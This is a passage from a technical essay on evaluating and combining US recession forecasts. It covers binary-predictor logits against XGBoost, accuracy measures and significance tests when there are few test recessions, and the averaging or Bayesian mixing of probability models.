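| Binary, ridge logit (main model) | 0.718 | 0.370 | 0.398 | 0.049 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Continuous, ridge logit | 0.501 | 0.286 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Continuous, eight components | 0.552 | 0.408 | 0.314 | 0.064 | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| Continuous, XGBoost | 0.584 | 0.338 | 0.351 | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.098 |
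| Binary, XGBoost | 0.583 | 0.300 | 0.269 | 0.065 | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| Binary, eight components, logit | 0.688 | 0.528 | 0.404 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.106 |
| Binary, eight components, XGBoost | 0.686 | 0.567 | 0.315 | 0.052 | 0.063 | 0.086 |

Three months ahead, replacing continuous predictors with binary ones raises the ridge logit's PR AUC from 0.501 to 0.718 but leaves XGBoost's almost unchanged, at 0.583 compared with 0.584. This makes sense because XGBoost's decision trees already split predictors at cut-offs, and a logit can capture such thresholds only if the predictors are transformed first.

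The main model's gain over XGBoost comes from the recession months. Three months ahead, its average squared error is 0.222 in recessions and 0.031 in expansions, compared with 0.513 and 0.015 for XGBoost with continuous predictors. In a summary of the study, the Philadelphia Fed stresses the model's performance at the start of recessions.

The forecasts at longer horizons look weaker when compared with a constant forecast. This comparison is not in the paper and uses the NBER dates. Forecasting the 1960–1989 recession rate every month would score about 0.084, and none of the twelve-month models beat that. Six months ahead, the main model scores 0.082, which is better than 0.084 but worse than the 0.078 from forecasting the test period's own recession rate, which nobody knew in 1990.

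These figures depend on the number of recession months in the test period. The paper reports 36, but its errors for recessions and expansions add up to the published totals only if there are 39 or 40, which suggests that the scores include the peak months as recession months. With 39 or 40, the two constant forecasts would score 0.086 and 0.093. The main model would then narrowly beat both at six months, and at twelve months it would beat the one that a forecaster could have used in 1990. With either count, the twelve-month probabilities are about as accurate as a constant.

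Some of the models may have a simpler fault, which is that the software gave recession months extra weight. Billakanti and Shin also fitted an unpenalised logit on a single predictor, the share of series giving a warning. Twelve months ahead, its Brier score was 0.253, slightly worse than always forecasting a 50 per cent chance of recession. An ordinary logit with such a weak predictor should give forecasts close to the base rate and score about 0.08 or 0.09. Extra weight on recession months is the most likely explanation, although the paper's formula doesn't include it. If that is the cause, correcting the intercept would improve the logits' Brier scores without changing their PR AUCs.

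The study also varied the number of cut-offs. With one cut-off for each of the database's eight sectors, such as housing or the labour market, the main model's twelve-month PR AUC rose from 0.398 to 0.508. With a separate cut-off for each of the 122 series, it fell to 0.313. Estimation error would produce this pattern. It would be unwise to adopt the sector version for its higher score, because the comparison used the test period itself.

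### How many series the gain needs

Billakanti and Shin end by repeating the test on small sets of predictors. One set contains only the ten-year Treasury yield minus the federal funds rate. Another has ten indicators that earlier studies recommend, including two spreads, three labour-market series, share prices and housing starts. An appendix adds a set of eight spreads and a set of eight series on jobs, output, income, housing and sales. For each set, they compare a logit on binary predictors with XGBoost on continuous ones.

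| Predictors | PR AUC, 3 months: binary / continuous | PR AUC, 12 months: binary / continuous | Brier, 12 months: binary / continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spread | 0.264 / 0.367 | 0.384 / 0.255 | 0.121 / 0.109 |
| Eight spreads | 0.529 / 0.490 | 0.451 / 0.416 | 0.103 / 0.086 |
| Eight real-economy series | 0.542 / 0.439 | 0.107 / 0.131 | 0.233 / 0.103 |
| Ten core indicators | 0.721 / 0.529 | 0.451 / 0.343 | 0.117 / 0.090 |
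| All 122 series | 0.718 / 0.584 | 0.398 / 0.351 | 0.087 / 0.098 |

The gain in ranking mostly holds. With ten indicators, the binary version has a higher PR AUC at every horizon, and three months ahead it matches the PR AUC with all 122. But the gain in the probabilities does not hold, since twelve months ahead the binary version has the worse Brier score in all four small sets. If recession months were given extra weight, that could account for part of this.

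These comparisons change both the form of the predictors and the type of model. Tree methods tend to do badly with few recessions, so a logit on the ten continuous indicators might also have beaten XGBoost, but the paper reports no such logit for the small sets. Only the full set allows a comparison using the same type of model, and there the yes/no step clearly helps the logit.

The table is also evidence against the idea that the method works by drawing on a large database. Twelve months ahead, the eight spreads and the ten core indicators both rank the months better than all 122 series do. Billakanti and Shin warn against concluding that small sets are better, because a forecaster does not know in advance which indicators to include. That is fair, since the studies that recommended the ten indicators were written after most of the test recessions. A forecaster who does not trust any short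 list can use all 122 series to avoid the risk of choosing the wrong one, and at three months ahead they rank the months almost as well.

### Why the gains fade with distance

In three studies using different methods, large sets of predictors have helped most at horizons of zero to three months. This is partly because short-horizon forecasts are often made during the recession they predict. Of the 36 recession months between 1990 and 2024, 25 came three months after another recession month, 16 came six months after one, and 6 came twelve months after one. Those 6 were all in the recession of 2007–2009.

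Once a recession has begun, dozens of series show it, each with its own noise, and pooling them works as in the example of the 50 series. Before it begins, few series contain any signal. Berge fitted a logit on each indicator alone, using the full sample from 1973 to 2013, and measured the fit by a pseudo R²:

| Indicator | Current month | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims for unemployment insurance | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
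| Industrial production | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Payroll employment | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Housing permits | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Ten-year minus three-month Treasury yield | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Yield on top-rated company bonds minus ten-year Treasury yield | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

For the current month, several indicators each explain a good deal. Twelve months ahead, the series on jobs and production explain almost nothing, which leaves a handful of closely related bond-market spreads. Including over a hundred other series in the average mostly adds noise, which is why the equally weighted forecast did so badly. Series that are useless alone could still help in combination, but there is little evidence of this at twelve months.

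The two horizons therefore need different models. For the next three months, a ridge logit or a few principal components of a large panel is a sensible choice, and yes/no warnings are an alternative worth testing on the same cycles. For a year ahead, a uniform penalty has the disadvantage of shrinking the coefficient on the term spread, the one strong predictor, along with all the others. A forecaster can leave the spread's coefficient free and penalise only the rest, so that the model returns to the benchmark when the other predictors add nothing. For future work, Fornaro proposes shrinking the coefficients of well-established predictors toward values from earlier studies instead of toward zero.

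## How much three or four recessions can show about which forecast is better

Most comparisons of recession forecasts rest on three to five test recessions. For example, Billakanti and Shin's main model beat XGBoost at every horizon between 1990 and 2024, but half of the recession months in that test came from the 2007–2009 recession. Some accuracy measures and most of the usual statistical tests make such a lead look far more certain than four recessions can justify.

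### Accuracy measures when recessions are scarce

The ROC AUC is undefined for a test period without a recession and means little when there is only one. A slow-moving predictor hardly changes during a short recession, so suppose the model gives every month of the recession the same probability. The ROC AUC is then the share of expansion months with a lower probability. For a useless predictor, that share is about equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so about one useless predictor in ten scores above 0.90. With four recessions of equal length, the score is the average of four such shares, and only about one useless predictor in 24 scores above 0.75.

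The ROC AUC can also be high when most alarms are false. Suppose a test period has 36 recession months and 384 expansion months, as 1990–2024 does, and a model ranks 38 of the expansion months above every recession month and the rest below. Its ROC AUC is 0.90, but its PR AUC is only 0.30. Billakanti and Shin's results have the same pattern. Twelve months ahead, their main model has a ROC AUC of 0.826 and a PR AUC of 0.398. A logit on eight principal components of the continuous data has a higher ROC AUC, 0.843, but a lower PR AUC, 0.314.

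The PR AUC has the drawback that it depends on how common recessions are in the test period. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of recession months and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of expansion months, in every business cycle. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, would still vary greatly:

| Business cycle | Recession months | Share of all months | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
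| April 1991 to November 2001 | 8 of 128 | 6.3% | 35% |
| December 2001 to June 2009 | 18 of 91 | 19.8% | 66% |
| July 2009 to April 2020 | 2 of 130 | 1.5% | 11% |

A forecaster therefore cannot compare PR AUCs from different test periods, or from studies that define the target differently.

Accuracy can be calculated for any test period, but a forecaster who always predicted "no recession" would have been right in 91 per cent of months from 1990 to 2024. Puglia and Tucker noted that the Brier score can also be calculated for a cycle without a recession, and it would have been a better choice than accuracy.

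The log score also works in every cycle, but a few months can decide it. Suppose model A gives 8 per cent in every expansion month from 1990 to 2024 and model B gives 7 per cent. The two agree in every recession month except March and April 2020, when A gives 20 per cent and B gives 2 per cent. B gains 4.2 nats on A over the 384 expansion months but loses 4.6 in those two, so A wins because of the pandemic. If B had given 0.1 per cent in those months, it would have lost 10.6 nats. The Brier score limits the penalty for a confident miss. With the same change, the amount by which B's total squared error exceeds A's over the two months would rise only from 0.64 to 0.72.

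### Tests that count months

In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed what is now the standard test for comparing two forecasts. Let dₜ be the difference between their losses in month t, for example in squared error, and let d̄ be its average over T months. The statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(S/T), where S = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁).

Here γ₀ is the variance of dₜ and γₖ is its covariance with the value k months earlier. For a forecast h months ahead, the usual version includes covariances only up to k = h − 1, because the errors of a good forecast should be unrelated when they are h or more months apart. But a model that misses a recession usually misses it for as long as it lasts, so dₜ stays correlated for much longer.

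In forecasts three months ahead, the average squared error of Billakanti and Shin's main model was 0.291 lower than XGBoost's in recession months and 0.016 higher in expansion months. With 40 recession months across four recessions, the count that fits their published totals, the overall average difference is 0.013 in the main model's favour, as published.

| Dependence allowed for in S | DM statistic | Two-sided p-value |
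|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.003 |
| Two months, the usual choice for h = 3 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| The full length of the recessions | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The real differences vary from month to month, which would change these numbers but probably not their order. The same data can give a p-value of 0.003 or 0.36, depending on whether the forecaster treats the sample as 420 months or as four recessions.

Allowing for the dependence in forecasts twelve months ahead requires estimating eleven covariances, and some of the estimates will be negative by chance. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that the estimate of the long-run variance, S, is frequently negative for forecasts several steps ahead, so the test statistic cannot be calculated. They examine estimators that are always positive, but these still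 rely on data from only four recessions.

When the benchmark is a special case of the richer model and the extra coefficient is truly zero, the two forecasts become identical as data accumulate. Both d̄ and its variance then shrink toward zero, and the usual critical values can be wrong. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) adds a small random amount to both the numerator and the denominator of the statistic to handle models that may overlap.

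Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, include estimation error when they compare forecasts. This suits recession forecasting, where estimation error can make a larger model forecast worse than a smaller one. To keep that error from vanishing as the sample grows, researchers usually fit the models on a rolling window of fixed length, which here means discarding old recessions.

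McNemar's test, which Puglia and Tucker used, looks only at months that one model classifies correctly and the other does not. If B months favour the first model and C favour the second, the statistic is

(|B − C| − 1)² / (B + C).

Suppose only the first model is right in 20 months and only the second is right in 5. McNemar's statistic, with the continuity correction, is then 7.84, which gives a p-value of 0.005 if months are independent. But the 20 months could all come from one recession that only the first model caught, and the 5 from one false alarm that only the first model raised. Each model would then have been right about one event that the other got wrong, and dividing the statistic by a design effect of 13 to allow for correlation between months gives a p-value of about 0.44.

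Puglia and Tucker also used Cochran's Q to compare all six of their algorithms at once. The p-value for a difference among the algorithms was below 0.0005 with the term spread alone, 0.12 with two predictors, 0.94 with three, 0.009 with four, 0.34 with five and below 0.0005 with six. It is hard to see why the choice of algorithm should matter with four predictors but not with three or five. The p-values would vary like this if they depended on whether a model catches one or two runs of months.

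A forecast encompassing test checks whether one forecast adds information to another. Billakanti and Shin fitted a probit of the recession indicator on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the forecasts from their main model and XGBoost. The coefficient on their main model had a p-value of 0.000 at three and six months and 0.005 at twelve. The coefficient on XGBoost was never significant at the 5 per cent level, and they conclude that XGBoost adds nothing. They describe no adjustment for dependence between months.

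Their own appendix supports a more cautious reading. It uses a block bootstrap, which joins randomly chosen runs of consecutive months into artificial test periods to preserve some of the dependence between months. They drew about 1,000 such periods and counted how often XGBoost beat the main model.

| Months ahead | Encompassing p-value, main model | XGBoost has the higher PR AUC | XGBoost has the lower Brier score |
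|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000 | 2.4% of samples | 11.4% |
| 6 | 0.000 | 35.6% | 43.6% |
| 12 | 0.005 | 32.9% | 25.1% |

The two methods address slightly different questions, because a forecast can add information and still score worse. Even so, at six months the test gives near certainty, while the resampling gives close to even odds. The main model's PR AUC at three months is 0.718, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.41 to 0.90.

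Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs averaged only seven months at the two shorter horizons and twelve at the longest. Runs that short split the 18-month recession of 2007–2009 into pieces that count as separate draws.

### Counting recessions instead of months

A simpler test counts the recessions in which each model scored better. If the two models are equally good, each has a probability of one half of scoring better in a given recession. The chance that the new model scores better in all four is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or 6.25 per cent, so even that result does not pass a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. Passing would take five out of five, which has a probability of 1/32, or about 3.1 per cent.

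| Recessions in the test | p-value if the new model wins them all | Chance that a model with an 80% chance in each recession wins them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 33% |
| 6 | 0.016 | 26% |

The last column shows how easily the test can miss a real improvement. A model that forecasts better than its rival in four out of five recessions in the long run has only a one-in-three chance of doing so in five recessions in a row. Recessions come about once every seven years, so going from four test recessions to six takes roughly 14 years.

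Failing this test is therefore weak evidence against a model, and four straight wins are still some evidence for one. They are about 6.6 times as likely from a model that wins 80 per cent of recessions as from one that wins half. Probit beat XGBoost in three of Puglia and Tucker's four test cycles. If each model were equally likely to win each cycle, the chance of probit winning at least three would be 5 in 16.

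The sign test ignores expansion months. A forecaster who always puts the chance of recession at 30 per cent will score better in every recession than one who always puts it at 12 per cent, but will usually score worse overall. Scoring each expansion together with the recession that ends it mostly fixes this.

The test also ignores how much better one model's forecasts were in each recession. A model could do slightly better in three mild recessions and much worse in the one severe recession. A forecaster can account for size by adding up the difference in log score within each cycle, then comparing the average of these totals with the averages obtained by reversing their signs in every possible way. Four cycles allow only 16 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is still 1/16. A t-test on the four totals can give a lower p-value, but it assumes that they come from a normal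 distribution, and four numbers are too few to check that.

### Four checks before trusting a lead

Since no test can extract much from four recessions, it is more useful to show the reader where a lead comes from.

1. Report the score for each cycle separately, including any unfinished one. The difference in log score adds up across cycles, so the reader can see each one's contribution to the total.
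2. Leave out one recession at a time and recalculate the lead. Probit's lead over XGBoost in Puglia and Tucker's test, for example, almost vanishes without the 1991–2001 cycle.
3. Resample whole cycles. With four cycles, about 32 per cent of resamples omit the recession of 2007–2009 altogether. If the lead disappears in those, it depends on that one recession. There are only 35 different combinations, so the resulting interval is rough.
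4. Report how many models were tried. If ten independent and useless models each have a 1/16 chance of winning all four recessions, the chance that at least one does is 48 per cent. With 106 models it is over 99.8 per cent, and six or seven of them should have a perfect record.

Puglia and Tucker report all 106 of their predictor sets. Because the sets share predictors, they amount to far fewer than 106 independent attempts, but that is still more than enough to produce a perfect record by luck. Sets that a researcher tries but doesn't report are a worse problem, because readers can't allow for them.

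### Whether to hold data back at all

A test period has only four recessions because the forecaster reserved the earlier ones for fitting. Some econometricians think that this is a mistake.

Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, start from a common finding, that a predictor is significant in the full sample but does not improve forecasts in a test period. Most researchers conclude that the in-sample result was spurious. Inoue and Kilian argue that the out-of-sample test may simply be too weak to detect a real relation. Their argument goes as follows:

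- Adding useless predictors improves the fit, but ordinary t-tests and F-tests already allow for that. When nobody has searched, an in-sample test at the 5 per cent level gives false positives 5 per cent of the time, as it should.
- Searching breaks this guarantee for both kinds of test. A researcher who backtests a model sees the result and can try another predictor, so the test period becomes part of the search. This happens even without any deliberate searching if several researchers try different predictors and journals publish only the significant ones.
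- Correcting the critical values for the search makes both kinds reliable again. The choice then depends on power, the chance of detecting a relation that exists, and splitting the sample reduces it.

In their simulations without a search, in-sample tests had more power than out-of-sample tests at every strength of relation and every sample split they tried. The advantage was largest for a one-sided t-test because it uses the expected sign of the coefficient, which standard out-of-sample tests ignore. When the researcher had searched over two predictors and corrected for the search, the one-sided test still did best, but the two-sided F-test no longer always beat out-of-sample tests that refit the model each period.

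In the published version, Inoue and Kilian (2005) add that changes in the underlying relation do not plausibly explain the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample results either. Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, agrees with much of this. He writes that the Diebold–Mariano test was intended for comparing forecasts, such as those of two survey panels, and that researchers comparing models have simpler and more compelling methods that use the full sample. He argues that out-of-sample comparisons of models "waste data by splitting samples".

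Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, reply that searching through models for a significant result is much easier in-sample. They simulated 50 observations of pure noise, chose the best-fitting model from a pool of candidate predictors, and compared its gain with the ordinary 5 per cent critical value. With 25 candidates, the best in-sample model exceeded that value more than 70 per cent of the time. Out of sample, the best four-predictor model exceeded it 5 per cent of the time only once the pool reached 20 candidates, which allow 4,845 different models.

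The protection comes from estimation error, which puts a larger model at a disadvantage out of sample. Hansen and Timmermann point out that some newer tests remove much of this protection by compensating larger models for the disadvantage. They also warn about choosing the date that splits the sample. In earlier work on simple regressions, they found that searching over split dates can raise a 5 per cent false positive rate to more than 20 per cent.

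The protection also applies only to beating the benchmark by a significant margin. By Hansen and Timmermann's formula, a single useless predictor beats the benchmark by at least a small margin about 35 per cent of the time when the fitting and test periods are equally long. The best of ten such predictors does so about 99 per cent of the time. A lower out-of-sample error, reported without a significance test or the number of attempts, is therefore very weak evidence that a predictor is useful.

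The two sides are partly answering different questions. Inoue and Kilian ask whether a relation exists. They say this differs from choosing the better forecasting model, which is what a recession forecaster needs to do, because a model that omits a real predictor may forecast better. They also see it as an advantage that an in-sample F-test can detect a relation that held in the 1970s and then faded, but such a relation can mislead a forecaster. In Choi and colleagues' work, adding the level of interest rates improved the fit to the recessions before 1996 but made later forecasts worse.

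The power calculations also apply poorly to recessions because they assume errors that can't be predicted from the past, while the errors in recession models come in long runs. Inoue and Kilian caution that their results are for large samples.

The case for in-sample tests is strongest when a forecaster chose the predictor and stated its sign in advance. A one-sided test can then use all nine recessions since 1960, instead of the four left for out-of-sample testing, if its critical value comes from simulated predictors as persistent as the real one. But economists picked most of the usual predictors after seeing those recessions, and no correction exists for an unrecorded search. For these predictors, out-of-sample results are more credible, though still optimistic. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both kinds of result, and note that a model with a good out-of-sample record but a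 poor in-sample fit probably owes its record to luck.

### Recessions in other countries

Data from other countries include more recessions, some of which had no influence on the choice of predictors for the United States. Billakanti and Shin's survey of the field lists a study by Bluedorn and colleagues of when recessions began in the G7 countries from 1970 to 2011, and one by Aastveit and colleagues that tested whether residential investment improves forecasts in 12 rich countries from 1960 to 2014. Other studies it lists cover Germany, Norway, Britain and the euro area.

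Recessions in different countries are not independent, however. The financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020 pushed most rich economies into recession at about the same time. If a model's results in any two countries have correlation ρ, n countries provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

| Correlation between countries | 7 countries are worth | 12 countries are worth |
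|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, no number of countries can provide more evidence than two independent ones. That would still be double the evidence from one country, which is a lot when the alternative is to wait decades. The relevant correlation is between countries in the gap between the two models' scores, not in the recessions themselves, and a forecaster can estimate it from the backtests. It is likely to be high when the models differ mainly in how they handled 2008. The checks above should then treat a worldwide recession as one event and leave it out for all countries at once.

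Pooling countries also assumes that the same predictors work the same way everywhere and that recessions are defined the same way. Few countries have a committee like the NBER's to date recessions. Billakanti and Shin report that Duarte and colleagues counted a euro-area recession when output fell in at least two of five consecutive quarters, a rule that can give different results from the NBER's judgement. Differences between countries in mortgage and bank lending could also change how strongly an inverted yield curve affects the economy.

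The most useful foreign recessions are ones the United States did not share. The euro area was in recession from late 2011 to early 2013 while the American economy grew. A forecaster who tests a model on European data for those years gets something close to a fifth independent recession. But the European Central Bank had cut its policy rate to 1 per cent by 2009, which left little room for the yield curve to invert. A term-spread model that missed this recession would therefore not necessarily be a bad model for the United States.

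## Selecting, shrinking or averaging the forecast to be issued

A forecaster can rarely tell from three or four test recessions which of two models is better, but still has to publish one number every month. Suppose a model with only the term spread puts the chance of recession at 20 per cent, and a richer model that also uses credit data puts it at 50 per cent. The forecaster can publish either forecast, shrink the richer model toward the simpler one, or average the two forecasts.

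### The loss from choosing the wrong model

If the true probability is p and the forecaster publishes q, the expected loss compared with publishing p is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The table applies this to the example, supposing that one of the two models is right.

| Published forecast | Expected loss if 20% is right (nats) | Expected loss if 50% is right (nats) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
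| 20%, spread only | 0 | 0.223 | 0.112 |
| 50%, richer model | 0.193 | 0 | 0.096 |
| 35%, average of the two | 0.054 | 0.047 | 0.051 |

For a forecaster with no idea which model is right, averaging roughly halves the expected loss. The spread-only model beats the equal average only if the forecaster is at least 76 per cent sure it is right. Even then, an average weighted by that confidence does better, at about 27 per cent. Choosing one model minimises the expected loss only if the forecaster is certain it is right.

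The choice of model matters very little when the models nearly agree. If they give 12 and 15 per cent, the wrong choice loses about 0.004 nats, so simplicity is a good enough reason to publish the benchmark. The models disagreed much more in April 2025, when the New York Fed economists' two versions gave 51 and 75 per cent. If 75 had been right, publishing 51 would have lost 0.12 nats.

Shrinking halfway means averaging the two models' index values, z, instead of their probabilities. In a probit, forecasts of 20 and 50 per cent have index values of −0.84 and 0. The midpoint, −0.42, gives a probability of 34 per cent, almost the same as the 35 per cent from averaging the probabilities. The methods differ more when one model is nearly certain. With forecasts of 2 and 50 per cent, shrinking gives 15 per cent and averaging gives 26. Averaging is therefore safer when the forecaster suspects that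 one model is too confident.

### A mixture that stays close to the best model

A Bayesian mixture starts with equal weights on M models. After each outcome, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the outcome, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

Suppose two models gave probabilities a₁ and b₁ to the first outcome, and a₂ and b₂ to the second. The mixture gave the first outcome (a₁ + b₁)/2 and the second (a₁a₂ + b₁b₂)/(a₁ + b₁). Multiplying the two cancels a₁ + b₁ and leaves (a₁a₂ + b₁b₂)/2. The same cancellation works for any number of months, so the probability P that the mixture gives to the whole history is the average of the models' probabilities P₁ to P_M. The guarantee, which Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, prove for any starting weights, then takes two lines:

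P = (P₁ + … + P_M)/M ≥ P_best/M,

−ln P ≤ −ln P_best + ln M.

For two models, ln M is 0.69 nats in total, however many months are forecast. The proof assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise, so it holds even when they are dependent across months.

In Choi and colleagues' test of forecasts twelve months ahead, the spread finished 7.7 nats ahead of the model with free coefficients. A mixture that started with equal weights and was updated without delay after each outcome would have finished 0.69 nats behind the spread and 7.0 ahead of the other model. If the forecaster instead starts with a weight of 0.8 on the benchmark, the mixture finishes at most 0.22 nats behind the benchmark and at most 1.61 behind the richer model. Even with equal weights on 106 models, as many as Puglia and Tucker's predictor sets, the mixture finishes at most 4.7 nats behind the best one. Estimating one useless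 coefficient over 700 months at a design effect of 13 loses more, 6.5 nats.

The guarantee is relative to the forecasts the models issued, so it does not remove their estimation error. Koolen and de Rooij also point out that this mixture never beats the best model's total. Other mixtures they describe allow the best model to change over time, but have a much weaker guarantee. With two models, 300 months and two changes in which model is best, a mixture set to the right average rate of switching can score up to 12.7 nats worse than the best sequence, which is more than the spread's whole lead in Choi and colleagues' test.

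### Outcomes that arrive too late

The proof assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. The outcome of a twelve-month forecast is not known for at least a year, and NBER announcements add more delay. A forecaster in January 2007 would have forecast January 2008, the first month of the recession, but learned the outcome only in December 2008. By then the forecaster had issued forecasts for every month of the recession, which ended in June 2009. The same was true of every US recession since 1980, so the weights on twelve-month forecasts could not have adjusted to any of these recessions in time to affect the forecasts for that recession.

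The delay also weakens the guarantee. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that a delay multiplies the worst-case loss relative to the best model, but only adds to it when outcomes come from a stable random process. The known remedy for the worst case is to rotate through separate copies of the mixture, one more than the number of months of delay, so that the outcome of each copy's last forecast is available before it makes another. With a delay of 12 months, the guarantee for two models becomes 13 × 0.69 = 9.0 nats. With 24 months it becomes 17.3, nearly the 19 nats that separated the spread from a constant forecast in Choi and colleagues' test.

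Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback*, object that each copy learns from only part of the data and that the copies share no information. Over 295 months, each of 25 copies would learn from about 12 outcomes. Their alternative keeps a single set of weights and updates it as outcomes arrive. Its guarantee requires a loss with an upper limit, such as squared error. For two models, 295 months and a delay of 12, even the best setting guarantees only that the total squared error will be at most about 51 above the better model's. A constant forecast's total squared error over those months was about 26, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. A mixture may still work well in practice, but with recessions the forecaster has to rely on judgement about the weights, not on the theorem.

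### How much weight a lead deserves

In a two-model mixture that started with equal weights, a model with a lead of L nats has a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−L)). The weight therefore depends on how much evidence the forecaster thinks 295 dependent months contain. The last column shows the mixture's forecast when the leading model gives a probability of 20 per cent and the other gives 50.

| Treatment of the 7.7-nat lead | Lead used (nats) | Leader's weight | Published forecast |
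|---|---|---|---|
| Months independent | 7.7 | 0.9995 | 20% |
| Divided by a design effect of 13 | 0.59 | 0.643 | 31% |
| Divided by a design effect of 20 | 0.385 | 0.595 | 32% |
| Average lead per month | 0.026 | 0.506 | 35% |

The middle rows are the most defensible, because the first row counts three recessions as overwhelming evidence and the last gives 25 years of forecasts the weight of a single month. The middle rows also give nearly the same forecast, so the forecaster does not need to know the design effect precisely.

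If model weights ignore dependence between months, a few months can decide them. In the earlier example, the first model gave a 20 per cent chance of recession for both March and April 2020, and the second gave 2 per cent. Those two months alone raise the first model's weight from 0.5 to 0.99. If its gain in log likelihood is divided by 13 to allow for dependence, the weight rises only to 0.59.

Economists have seen this kind of overconfidence in larger models. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) re-examined a comparison of nine versions of a standard macroeconomic model that had given one version a probability of 0.99. They drew 1,000 artificial samples by joining blocks of the original data. In 35 per cent of the samples one version had a probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied among five. They prove, for linear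 regressions, that such swings grow when the models make very different predictions, have many unshared coefficients, and underestimate how variable the data are. A richer model that contains the spread shares a coefficient with the benchmark, so comparing these two is less prone to the problem than comparing a bond-market model with a model of jobs and production.

Dividing the log-likelihood by a design effect is known as tempering. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), which concerns predictive models in biology, traces it to Kish's 1965 work on clustered survey samples. It also reports that, in the study's own preregistered test, a tempered score did not fix the problem it was meant to fix. Tempering also weakens the worst-case guarantee. When the log-likelihood is divided by 20, the mixture can finish up to 20 × 0.69 ≈ 13.9 nats behind the best model, because weight moves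 away from a bad model slowly. A forecaster who tempers accepts this to avoid abandoning a good model after one bad recession.

Choosing the amount of tempering by how well it forecasts would be unwise. When McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) tried this with tempered estimates of a model's coefficients in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, cross-validation in small samples mostly selected one of the extremes, either ignoring the data or treating the best-fitting coefficients as certain. A design effect calculated from the persistence of the data avoids another round of tuning on the same recessions.

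### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Many studies have found that combining forecasts with estimated weights is no more accurate than weighting them equally, a result economists call the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is estimation error. If the best weights are equal, estimating them can only make the forecast worse. A 2022 review, *Forecast combinations*, describes work by Elliott showing that even the best possible weights often improve on equal ones by too little to offset the error from estimating them.

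Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) also blame the tests in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They simulated two models whose best weights were 0.25 and 0.75 and tested whether estimated weights beat equal ones. With fewer than 1,000 observations, half of them used for fitting, the test detected the difference less than half the time. They show that estimating the models and weights together, rather than in sequence, solves the problem when it is feasible. With nine recessions this is less attractive, because it adds a parameter to a problem that already has too many.

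The individual models in a combined forecast probably deserve more attention than their weights. *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (2022) shows that, at least in large samples, the sampling variability of the combination's measured accuracy comes from estimating the models' coefficients, not from estimating the weights.

Averaging two models' forecasts with fixed equal weights gives a total log score no worse than the average of their totals, though it lacks the Bayesian mixture's 0.69-nat guarantee. In Choi and colleagues' twelve-month test, an equal average would have scored at most 3.9 nats worse than the spread. An equal average can also beat both models, which the Bayesian mixture cannot. Suppose model A gives a recession probability of 60 per cent in the eight months of one recession and 5 per cent in the eight months of the next,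 while model B does the opposite. Each model loses 28.1 nats over the 16 months, and so does the mixture. The equal average gives 32.5 per cent in every month and loses 18.0 nats. It has this kind of advantage whenever different predictors signal different recessions.

Equal weights work only if every model is worth including, and at any given horizon most of Berge's 18 indicators were not. Equal weights are a sensible starting point for two or three models, each included for a good reason, and one model's lead over the others, once tempered, will rarely move the weights far from equal.

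### Uncertain coefficients

A published probability usually treats the estimated coefficients as if they were known. To include their uncertainty, the forecaster averages the probability over the plausible values of the coefficients. In a probit this has an exact formula. If the index has mean m and variance v because the coefficients are uncertain,

p = Φ(m/√(1 + v)).

The formula follows from the probit model, in which a recession occurs when the index plus a standard normal error is above zero. Uncertainty about the index adds a second normal error, with variance v, so the total variance is 1 + v.

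| Index m | Coefficients known (v = 0) | Index variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| −1 | 16% | 24% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 76% |

Allowing for uncertainty in the coefficients pulls every forecast toward 50 per cent, which matters most when the forecast is confident. If a recession month follows an index of −3, the log loss is 6.6 nats when the coefficients are treated as known and 4.1 when their uncertainty is included. In an expansion month, including the uncertainty adds only 0.016 nats to the loss, so it lowers the average loss if more than about one in 160 months with this index turns out to be a recession month.

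The variance grows as the predictors move away from their average. In May 2023 the spread was −1.71 and the New York Fed model's index was 0.549, which implies a 71 per cent probability of recession. Suppose the reported standard error of the slope was 0.08 and the spread averaged 1.5 points in the fitting data. The index would then have a standard deviation of 0.08 × 3.21 = 0.26, and the forecast would fall to 70 per cent. With a design effect of 13, the true standard error would be 3.6 times as large and the forecast would be 66 per cent. This five-point correction would not have prevented the false alarm.

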